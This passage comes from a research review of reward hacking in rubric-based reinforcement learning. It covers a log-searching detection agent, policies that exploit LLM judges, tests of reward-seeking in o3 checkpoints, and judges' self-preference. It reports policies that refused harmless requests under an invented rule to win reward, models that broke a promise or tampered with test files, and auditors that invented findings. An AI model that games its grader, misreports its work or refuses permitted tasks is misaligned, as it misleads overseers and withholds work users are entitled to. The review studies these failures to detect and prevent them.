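Wang and colleagues define exploitability as how quickly a shortcut spreads once a policy has found a bias, and connect it to how easily the policy can produce the feature the judge favors. They explicitly asked Qwen3-4B to include each feature, 300 times per feature, and had the biased judge check the results. The model succeeded every time with particular words, 98.7% of the time with a warm closing, and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the format.

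The format was also the only shortcut that spread slowly. In every other hacked run, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. In the health run where the shortcut was using particular words, it rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, though Wang and colleagues smoothed that curve more heavily.

This explanation is plausible but hardly tested, because it rests on one slow run and one difficult feature. The size of the bonus barely changed how fast the format spread. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the format reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312. If the policy couldn't produce the format reliably, a larger reward might make little difference. But the same figures would appear if the format was spreading for a reason unrelated to the bonus. Its frequency in the run without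 a bonus would help to tell these explanations apart.

If difficulty does slow the spread, it offers little protection in the long run. Wang and colleagues trained a model with only four billion parameters, and a more capable policy should be able to write a three-part structure easily.

### Finding the onset from training logs

Ordinary training has no clean score to compare with the reward, so Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with tools for searching a training log. For each answer, the log gives the training step, prompt, rubric, answer and combined reward, but not the clean score or the bonus. Unlike the self-internalization gap that Mahmoud and colleagues proposed, RHDA does not need the policy's own probabilities.

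The agent first compares answers from early and late in training and forms a hypothesis about what has changed. It then counts the suspected feature at several steps in between, finds where its frequency rises, and samples that stretch more densely. Finally, it reads high-scoring answers to check the hypothesis and either reports an onset with supporting evidence or stops without an alert. In one health run, the agent noticed the "feel free" closing, measured its frequency across the log, and dated the onset to step 91, which matched the reference date.

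Wang and colleagues compared RHDA with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with fixed monitors that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table shows each method's total error, in training steps, across the six hacked runs.

| Detector | Total error | Error outside the range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
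| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |

The best version of RHDA was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs. Its remaining error, 82 steps, comes from the format run, where its answer of step 383 is well inside the range of 301 to 443. Claude Code did worse with the same underlying model, which suggests that the search procedure helped. A second fixed monitor, which was also given the rewards, missed three runs as well. The fixed monitors read the policy's reasoning along with its answers, but they could not return to a suspicious stretch and look more closely.

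The agent can still fail if it searches badly. In one attempt with a weaker model, it compared only the beginning and end of an instruction run and reported an onset at step 631, the final checkpoint, when the reference onset was step 116. The reported onsets are averages over repeated attempts that raised an alert, so a developer who ran the agent once could expect larger errors.

RHDA can date a hack accurately but misidentify it. With Qwen3.5-397B, it dated the self-praise in the health run to step 459, one step from the reference, but labelled the behaviour a format template. In the run with warm closings, its date was four steps outside the range, and it mislabelled the closings as longer answers. A developer who trusted either label would try to fix the wrong part of the reward.

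All six runs in this comparison were hacked, so the totals measure how well the detectors identify when hacking starts, but not how often they would raise false alarms on healthy runs. The task was also easier than it would be in practice. Each run had one planted bias with a constant bonus, and most of the rewarded features leave words or phrases that a program can count. Some of RHDA's tools check for signs of known shortcuts. GPT-4o-mini's tendency to credit half-met requirements leaves no such phrase, and an agent would have to understand the medical content to notice it.

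Real judges also have several biases, and correcting one can make another worse. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), features that wrongly earn reward tend to be correlated, so when developers remove one from the reward, training shifts towards the others. In its language-model example, this shift made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open factual questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed about the same. A developer who removed the bonus for self-praise from a real judge would therefore need to keep checking the logs for signs that the policy was exploiting another bias.

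## Policies that learn what a judge will reward

The CHERRL researchers chose each judge's bias and knew what to look for. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale instead left the policy to find the judge's weaknesses. They trained small judges to imitate a much larger one, then trained policies against the small judges. Each judge gives a whole answer one score from 0 to 9, under general rules about following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, rather than marking a checklist. The experiments therefore bear on rubric rewards mainly through one test, in which the judge also received a rubric.

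### Judges trained to imitate a larger model

The standard was gpt-oss-120b, the open model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong verifier. It scored about 164,000 answers to everyday instructions, and Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges give a score immediately. Others write out their reasoning first. They learned to do so by copying gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning and then practised with GRPO, where a well-formed score earned the reward

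$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and $s$ is gpt-oss-120b's. A judge that is off by one point loses about 1% of the reward, and one that is off by three points loses 11%.

The policies were three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out instructions.

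With the judges that scored immediately, most policies reached the full 9 from the training judge, while the score from gpt-oss-120b followed the familiar pattern of rising and then dropping sharply. Larger judges generally raised the peak and delayed the drop, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the drop, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b's score also kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Judged by the two scores alone, the training would have looked successful.

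Liu and colleagues then read the answers and found that the policies were refusing harmless requests, inventing a rule that forbade them, and praising the refusal. The Llama policy did this consistently in the 100 answers the researchers inspected.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, between DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored lower, 39.1%, on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the policies trained from the two Qwen models did not match its results.

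The judge's instructions already contained rules against manipulation, because policies in preliminary runs had produced similar text. Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at this exact pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in training, where penalising the hacks a monitor catches can teach a policy to use hacks the monitor misses.

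### Agreement with the standard was a poor guide

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
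| 14B, immediate score, with rubric | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned with GRPO only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The two 4B judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, but only the one that had copied its reasoning led to policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to be effective. But the training ended in refusals, so it is hard to call the judge effective. A judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b probably also learns its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits them gets high scores from both. The judge trained only with GRPO had different weaknesses, and exploiting those did not earn high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

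The length of the judges' reasoning also mattered. Judges that had learned to write about 43 tokens of reasoning led to more severe reward hacking than those that wrote about 200, and both gave worse results than judges that wrote nearly 1,000.

The second row of the table shows the test with rubrics. For each instruction, gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric, which the 14B judge received both while it learned to score and while it supplied rewards. On fixed answers, the rubrics raised the judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning and from 87.8 to 89.7 afterwards. The policies still learned to hack the reward, even though the fine-tuned judge with rubrics had slightly higher agreement than the 8B reasoning judge.

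This counts against the hope that a good rubric makes a weak judge safe to train against. It is weaker evidence about checklists that a verifier marks item by item, because this judge still gave one overall score, much as Gunjal and colleagues' judge did in the variant where it read the whole rubric. Marking each item separately should make it harder for a refusal to earn credit for naming warning signs or asking about medicines, although GPT-4o-mini's tendency to credit hints suggests that the protection would be partial. Liu and colleagues didn't test item-by-item marking, and they didn't give rubrics to the reasoning judges.

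### When the reference score is an artefact

A reference score can reveal reward hacking only if the reference grader rejects what the policy has learned. If Liu and colleagues had kept the checkpoint that gpt-oss-120b scored highest, they would have chosen one from late in training, when the policy was refusing to answer. They learned more from reading 100 answers than from either score.

Liu and colleagues' reference, gpt-oss-120b, was also not fully independent of the training judge, which had learned from its scores and reasoning. GPT-4.1 didn't supply that training data, but it also comes from OpenAI, and they didn't run the benchmark with a judge from another developer. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel uses models from three companies and is probably harder to fool, although under its unanimity rule a policy needs to fool only one member.

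Liu and colleagues also tried judges that compare two answers instead of scoring one. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that the judge ranked below it. Training took about six times as long, and the resulting Llama policy again earned high scores by writing text aimed at the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3.

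*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports better results with comparisons. The researchers trained a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When the reward scored one investigation at a time, the policy learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations worked better, though the researchers also had to include models with no hidden behaviours to keep false alarms low. They had planted the hidden behaviours, so a finding was either true or false. Creative writing has no such fact to check, which may partly explain why the two results differ.

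### Habits and beliefs about the grader

The Llama policy's answers contain text aimed at an evaluator, but training can produce such text even if a policy has no idea that it is being graded. If a few sampled answers happen to include self-praise and score higher, GRPO makes self-praise more likely. The small model that Prime Intellect trained to put the word "forgotten" into forest stories only had to produce the word now and then for training to reinforce it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives a coding example of such a reinforced habit, in which a model learns to mark difficult tests as skipped without ever reasoning about reward.

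A policy could instead have learned something about its grader and adjust its answers accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where a belief is information that the model acts on. Reward-seeking and habit can look identical in ordinary training. But when the model's information about the grader changes, a habit should persist, while reward-seeking behaviour should follow the grader's new preference.

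The simplest test is to mention a grader in the prompt. In one example, the user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 answered 4. Højmark and colleagues picked this example because it is striking, and they don't trust the method in general. Some models recognised that they were being tested and sided with the user because they reasoned that graders would reward doing so.

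Reading a model's reasoning can also miss reward-seeking, since a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They generated thousands of documents about a fictional world, such as news articles, memos and style guides, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In the first version, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second version swaps these preferences. The documents describe only what the grader and users prefer and never show a model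 acting on those preferences, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

The two parties' preferences must conflict. In early experiments that included only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a model trying to please users could look as if it were pleasing the grader.

Both copies then write code, and the researchers compare how often a feature, such as a comprehension, appears. Let $p_G$ be its rate in the copy whose documents have the grader preferring it, and $p_D$ its rate in the copy whose documents have the other party preferring it. The gap between the copies, in log-odds, is

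$$\ln\frac{p_G}{1-p_G} - \ln\frac{p_D}{1-p_D}$$

Log-odds keep rates near 0% or 100% comparable with the rest. A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. A fixed habit of writing comprehensions would appear in both copies and cancel out.

The researchers applied this test to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used three coding style choices and 14 sets of coding tasks, and paired the grader in turn with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest in all three pairings. In pairings without the grader, the gap between the two authorities changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about authorities. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence was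 mixed on some other tasks.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while in the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The first two columns of figures below show how often the model broke its promise, and the last column applies the formula above to those rates.

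| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it had trained on any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though leadership then wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

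### A model trained to hack

Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately trained two open models on coding problems until they learned to alter the test files instead of solving the problems. The documents never mentioned this trick. If the training had taught the models nothing else, it shouldn't have made their choice between comprehensions and loops depend more on the grader's preferences.

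The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Both averages are for one coding feature on short Python problems, though the gaps also grew on most of the other tasks.

The result for gpt-oss-120b is the best evidence that training on a flawed reward can teach more than a habit. Kimi also learned to tamper with test files, but its response to beliefs about the grader changed much less, so similar cheating may be more habitual in one model than in another. That comparison is uncertain because the documents concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company. Still, Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalized the training more than Kimi had.

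Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to imperfect training of that model, but the result is still a reason to trust changes between checkpoints more than the size of any single gap.

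The rise during o3's training was found in one run, and the first attempt to reproduce it in another model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The failure is weak evidence against the original result, since Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment to make the method reliable and warn that a null result may only mean that the documents didn't work. But whether reinforcement learning usually has this effect remains an open question.

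Olmo does seem to become more aware of evaluation. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that the model mentioned being evaluated about twice as often after roughly three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The two findings are compatible, because a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour to suit the grader.

### What this means for rubric training

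None of the experiments on reward-seeking used rubrics. The documents described a code grader, and Redwood's models had trained on unit tests. For policies trained on rubrics or with general judges, most of the evidence, such as the spread of planted closings and trigger words, fits reinforced habits. The Llama policy's refusals also look like a habit, since it gave the same kind of reply to every prompt. But nobody changed these policies' beliefs about their judges, so reward-seeking can't be ruled out.

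Theory also suggests that narrow training produces habits. Using a toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that more diverse training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. A habit earns reward only on tasks like those where it arose, while working out what the grader rewards can earn it on any task. By this argument, a policy trained only on medical questions against one verifier would mostly acquire habits, and a large model trained on many tasks with many graders would be more likely to seek reward.

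The same test could show whether a rubric-trained medical policy adds disclaimers out of habit or in response to what it has learned about the verifier. Researchers would train one copy on documents in which the verifier rewards disclaimers and patients dislike them, and another on documents in which the reverse is true. If both copies kept adding disclaimers at the same rate, the behaviour would be a habit, and correcting the reward should train it away. If the rate changed to match what the documents described the verifier as rewarding, correcting the reward might only teach the policy what the new verifier rewards, and its answers could change again wherever it predicted that no one would grade them.

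## Verifiers that favour their own models' answers

Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans and used a frozen copy of the same model to grade them. If language models grade their own writing more leniently than other writing, the reward is biased from the first step of training. This self-preference is hard to measure because a model may rate its own answers highly simply because they are good.

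### Wrong marks that a program can catch

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by using criteria whose correct verdicts were known. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as using no commas, and a program checks whether an answer obeys them. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the researchers turned 5,685 of its hidden tests into criteria. Twelve models from five families wrote answers, and each model then marked all the answers.

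Only failed criteria can reveal undeserved credit. Let $F(J,G)$ be the share of the criteria failed by model $G$ that judge $J$ wrongly marks as met. The self-preference ratio is

$$S_J = \frac{F(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|U_J|}\sum_{G \in U_J} F(J,G)}$$

where $U_J$ is the set of models from other families. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone has a ratio of 1.

| Judge and benchmark | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
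|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, IFEval | 52 of 65 (80.0%) | 61.7% | 1.30 |
| GPT-5, IFEval | 7 of 32 (21.9%) | 14.9% | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-235B, LiveCodeBench | 60 of 953 (6.3%) | 7.6% | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, LiveCodeBench | 253 of 853 (29.7%) | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 20.15 |

On LiveCodeBench, six of the twelve judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as passed when the code was their own. On IFEval, eleven judges were more likely to make this error on their own answers, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make it on its own code as on other models' code, mainly because it almost never passed other models' faulty code. Its 128 wrong passes on its own code make up about 2% of all the tests, so they would raise its score by only about two points.

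Judges favoured their own models' answers much more when they compared two answers side by side than when they marked criteria. On IFEval, giving GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet more time to reason didn't reduce this bias.

### Favouritism or a blind spot

A model that misunderstands a programming problem will write faulty code and may well misunderstand the problem again when it marks that code. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this kind of difficulty explains most reported self-preference. They took questions that a judge had answered badly and measured how likely it was to vote for its own answer over a better one. They then repeated the measurement, replacing the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference went beyond this baseline.

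Some larger models kept a clear bias. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

Pombal and colleagues compare a judge's errors on its own failures with its errors on other models' failures, but some failures are harder to spot than others. To account for this, they ran a closer check on GPT-5, using only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, depending on the comparison. This check covered only one judge and a little over 200 tests per comparison. Two programs can also fail the same test because of different mistakes, and GPT-5 may overlook only the kind it makes itself. The cause matters less in training, because the policy receives undeserved reward either way.

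### Medical answers without an answer key

A program can't grade HealthBench answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large models, one from each family, as the reference. They subtracted each judge's average leniency before comparing its scores with the reference. By this measure, Gemma-3-4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6.

These two judges are the extremes, and five of the twelve judges scored their own answers slightly too low. Gemma's figure of 10.9 points also overstates its favouritism. Four unrelated judges from the Llama and Qwen families overrated its answers by 3 to 5 points, so part of that figure probably reflects weaknesses in the answers that the reference panel notices and smaller judges miss. GPT-5 is a clearer case of favouritism, because no other judge overrated its answers by more than 2 points.

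Self-preference was slightly stronger on criteria that describe faults. It was also stronger in conversations about emergency referrals, where overlooking a fault could be dangerous.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* uses rankings to measure how much models favour their own answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The bias for an answer is its average rank from the other seven models minus its rank from the model that wrote it. An answer ranked 4.3rd on average by the others and 2nd by its own model has a bias of +2.3. Because both ranks are for the same answer, writing better answers does not in itself make a model look biased. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, with biases ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

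When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without a rubric, the average bias was 1.26 places, and seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured their own answers. These results provide little evidence about checklists, because the rubric consisted of five broad scales, such as accuracy and completeness, and the judges' rankings didn't have to follow their scores. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, but it ranked them 2.2 places higher.

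Hiding the models' names didn't reduce the bias either. On the same 200 questions, it averaged 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown.

Comparing ranks for the same answer controls for differences in quality but not in preferences. A model that favours detailed sourcing will tend to write well-sourced answers and rank them highly, and physicians might agree with its rankings. The study's physician review could help settle this, but it was still incomplete.

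### A taste for familiar text

Since judges favour their own answers without seeing names, they are probably responding to something in the text. One possible explanation is predictability, because a model finds text like its own easier to predict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers they had not written themselves. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other judges. This effect shrank by 61% after adjusting for how predictable each judge found the text, but did not shrink after adjusting for human opinions of the answers. The link with predictability is only an association, and in Pombal and colleagues' coding test, self-preference remained even among the answers that judges found most predictable.

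Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether training makes judges favour predictable writing. They studied two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through each stage of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The model from each stage wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

Post-training made the models' stories more predictable. Measured by a model from the other family, surprise per token fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2's stories and by about 24% for Zephyr's. The models' preferences as judges hardly changed. When they chose the better of two stories, their estimated preference for the more predictable one never rose by as much as one percentage point, though the data don't rule out a rise of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

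This is good evidence against the idea that post-training teaches small judges to reward predictable writing. It is weaker evidence against self-preference, because no judge evaluated its own family's stories and none used a rubric. Even if a judge's preference for familiar text stayed constant, it could still come to favour its own family more, because the later stories were increasingly familiar to each family's trained model.

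### One policy, five judges

Self-preference measured on fixed answers does not necessarily harm training, because GRPO cancels any bonus that every answer receives. But the bias can weaken the reward signal. On IFEval, Qwen3-235B wrongly passed 80% of its own failing answers, against 62% of those from unrelated models. By the formula for random marking errors given earlier, the useful part of its reward would be at most 20% of full strength on its own answers and 38% on the others'. The bias could also steer training if the judge gave the largest bonus to the answers most like its own writing.

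In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, which none of the studies above did. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with Gunjal and colleagues' prompts and rubrics. They trained it against five judges and later added GPT-4o as a sixth. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. The table shows scores out of 100 on the English part of HealthBench, as marked by two graders.

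| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 25.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |

When GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, training against the best judge produced about twice the gain of training against the worst. The choice of judge also affected answer length. In a test that cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, 97% of answers from the policy trained against gpt-oss-120b reached the limit, compared with 16% from the policy trained against Gemini. With its answers cut short, the gpt-oss-120b policy scored below the untrained model.

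The policies trained against the two GPT judges lost 3.1 and 5.1 points when GLM, the second grader, regraded the same answers, while the others lost 2 points or less. Liu and colleagues say that the rankings remain similar, but DeepSeek goes from a tie for first place among the single judges to a lead of more than 2 points. Most likely, the policies trained against GPT judges had learned to produce what those judges reward, which a GPT grader then also rewarded.

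A Qwen model wrote all the answers, so this is not self-preference in the strict sense. The judge from the policy's own family, Qwen3-235B, produced one of the weaker policies, but the judges differ in too many other ways for that to mean much. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how strongly each judge favoured its own writing, so the experiment can't show whether self-preference on fixed answers predicts what a policy learns.

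### Combining two judges

Averaging several judges' ratings may not solve this problem. A policy trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings scored 30.7, between the scores for Gemini alone (29.6) and DeepSeek alone (33.8). Liu and colleagues argue that when two judges strongly disagree, the average reflects neither judge's opinion. In one training example, an essential criterion required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, but the answer said that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5 and a DeepSeek judge rated it 1.96, so the average would have been about 3.5 despite the clear violation.

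Their method, RaRE, changes the average in two ways. First, it gives more weight to confident judges. A judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the program reads the probability $p(k)$ that the judge assigned to each rating $k$. From these it computes an expected rating $E$ and a confidence $c$:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k), \qquad c = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{5}(k-E)^2\,p(k)}$$

The reward is the average of the judges' expected ratings, weighted by each judge's confidence $c$ and divided by 5. Suppose one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is split evenly between 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4 and 3, and their confidences are 1 and 0.5. The weighted average is 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

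Second, RaRE drops answers on which the judges disagree too much. In medicine, the limit was a gap of 1.2 points between their ratings. The program replaces a dropped answer's reward with the mean reward of the remaining answers in its group, so the answer's advantage is zero and it has no effect on the policy. The answer in the example just given stays, because the gap is 1 point, but the bone-marrow answer would be dropped. Confidence weighting alone could hardly have lowered the bone-marrow answer's reward, because GPT-4o-mini rated it 5 with almost full confidence.

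| Judges and reward | All answers kept | Disputed answers dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, plain average | – | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 | 36.4 |

The full method scored 36.4, against 33.9 for the best single judge, and it also came first under GLM's grading, with 35.5. It is less clear how much each part contributes. Liu and colleagues call dropping answers the most effective part, but dropping without confidence weighting scored only 29.5 with the second pair of judges, well below either judge alone. The results also depend heavily on the limit. With Gemini and DeepSeek, on a sample of 1,000 conversations, a limit of 1.2 points beat keeping every answer, while limits of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 all did worse. Chance differences between training runs could explain this pattern, and Liu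 and colleagues report no repeated runs for HealthBench. They did repeat the science training five times, and the gain over the best single judge on GPQA Diamond (41.2% against 40.6%) was not statistically significant.

Even when dropping works, it can discard a correct judgment. The DeepSeek judge was right about the bone-marrow answer, but the policy receives no penalty for that answer. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could also discard a case in which only one judge notices a safety problem.

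### When every judge makes the same mistake

An error that all the judges share is harder to deal with, because it causes no disagreement. The filter keeps the answer, and if the judges are all confident, the weighting changes nothing. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes, even with access to the correct answers.

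Majority voting is also a limited remedy for self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's marks with the vote of five judges from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20 to 4.2. On IFEval, voting brought no statistically significant reduction. The judges also agreed more often than chance on criteria that all twelve models had failed, which suggests they were passing some of the same faulty answers.

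None of these studies trained a policy against an ensemble with a known shared error. Wang and colleagues' method of planting a bias would make this fairly simple to test. Researchers could plant the same bias in both judges for one run and in only one judge for another, then compare how far the policy exploits it in each run.

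## Machine-written rubrics and the faults they hand on

Models wrote the rubrics in many of the experiments described so far, and a fault in a rubric affects every verifier that applies it. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest published collections, with rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on it, as did Ryu and colleagues.

### How RubricHub's generators work

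The prompts come from existing datasets in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat. For each prompt, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each write 3 to 25 criteria with weights of up to 10. They work separately from a reference answer and a list of principles, such as testing only one thing per criterion. A model merges their lists, and then a model compares two high-scoring answers and adds stricter criteria to separate them. Medical and writing prompts end up with more than 30 criteria on average.

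A generator's habits can enter the rubric at each step. The instructions for the first step tell the model to turn safety notes, clarifications and formatting in the reference answer into requirements, even if the prompt doesn't require them. If a model wrote the reference answer, its habit of closing with advice to see a doctor becomes a requirement for other answers. Merging lists from several models can add what one model missed, but it can't correct habits they all share. The instructions for the last step don't specify which of the two answers is better, so the generator chooses by its own preferences.

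The merging step also keeps criteria separate unless they mean exactly the same thing. One published rubric concerns a patient whose foot turns red when it is on the floor after ankle surgery. It gives 10 points for naming gravity and circulatory changes as the likely cause, and 8 for describing how gravity makes blood pool in the foot. It also gives 9 points for distinguishing harmless redness from a serious problem, and 10 for listing the warning signs. The same few sentences could meet both criteria in each pair.

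Li and colleagues also tried adding criteria that penalise mistakes. The policy, Qwen3-14B-Base, scored 63.2 on HealthBench with these criteria and 66.2 without them, so the researchers kept only positive weights. They blame the verifier, which marks negative criteria poorly. Keeping only positive weights probably contributed to the shortage of absence-based criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues found. HealthBench is also a weak test of penalties, because about three-quarters of its weight is on presence-based criteria.

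The later steps added less than the basic method. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 22.8 before training and 60.9 after training on rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote directly. Adding the principles and reference answers raised the score to 63.8, merging several models' lists raised it to 65.0, and the stricter criteria raised it to 66.2. Li and colleagues give no margins of error, so the last two gains could be due to chance.

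People compared their own marks with the verifiers' on 940 criteria. This tested the verifiers' marking, but not whether the criteria were medically correct or complete.

### Reference answers and contrasts

A reference answer shows what a good answer contains, but not how other answers go wrong. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from pairs of answers in which one is labelled as better. A large model analyses each answer, quoting passages to support its points, then condenses the differences between the two into a short rubric. The method keeps the rubric only if a judge using it picks the answer labelled as better. A smaller model learns to write rubrics from 3,000 such examples.

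In one test, a user asked for an executive summary of a company's website. Without a rubric, the judge preferred a long, heavily formatted answer that broke off mid-sentence to a short one. The contrast-based rubric required a complete summary and ruled out headings and bullet points that the user hadn't requested, and with it the judge chose the short answer. A rubric based on a good reference answer could easily omit the completeness requirement, because a complete answer gives no reason to check for truncation.

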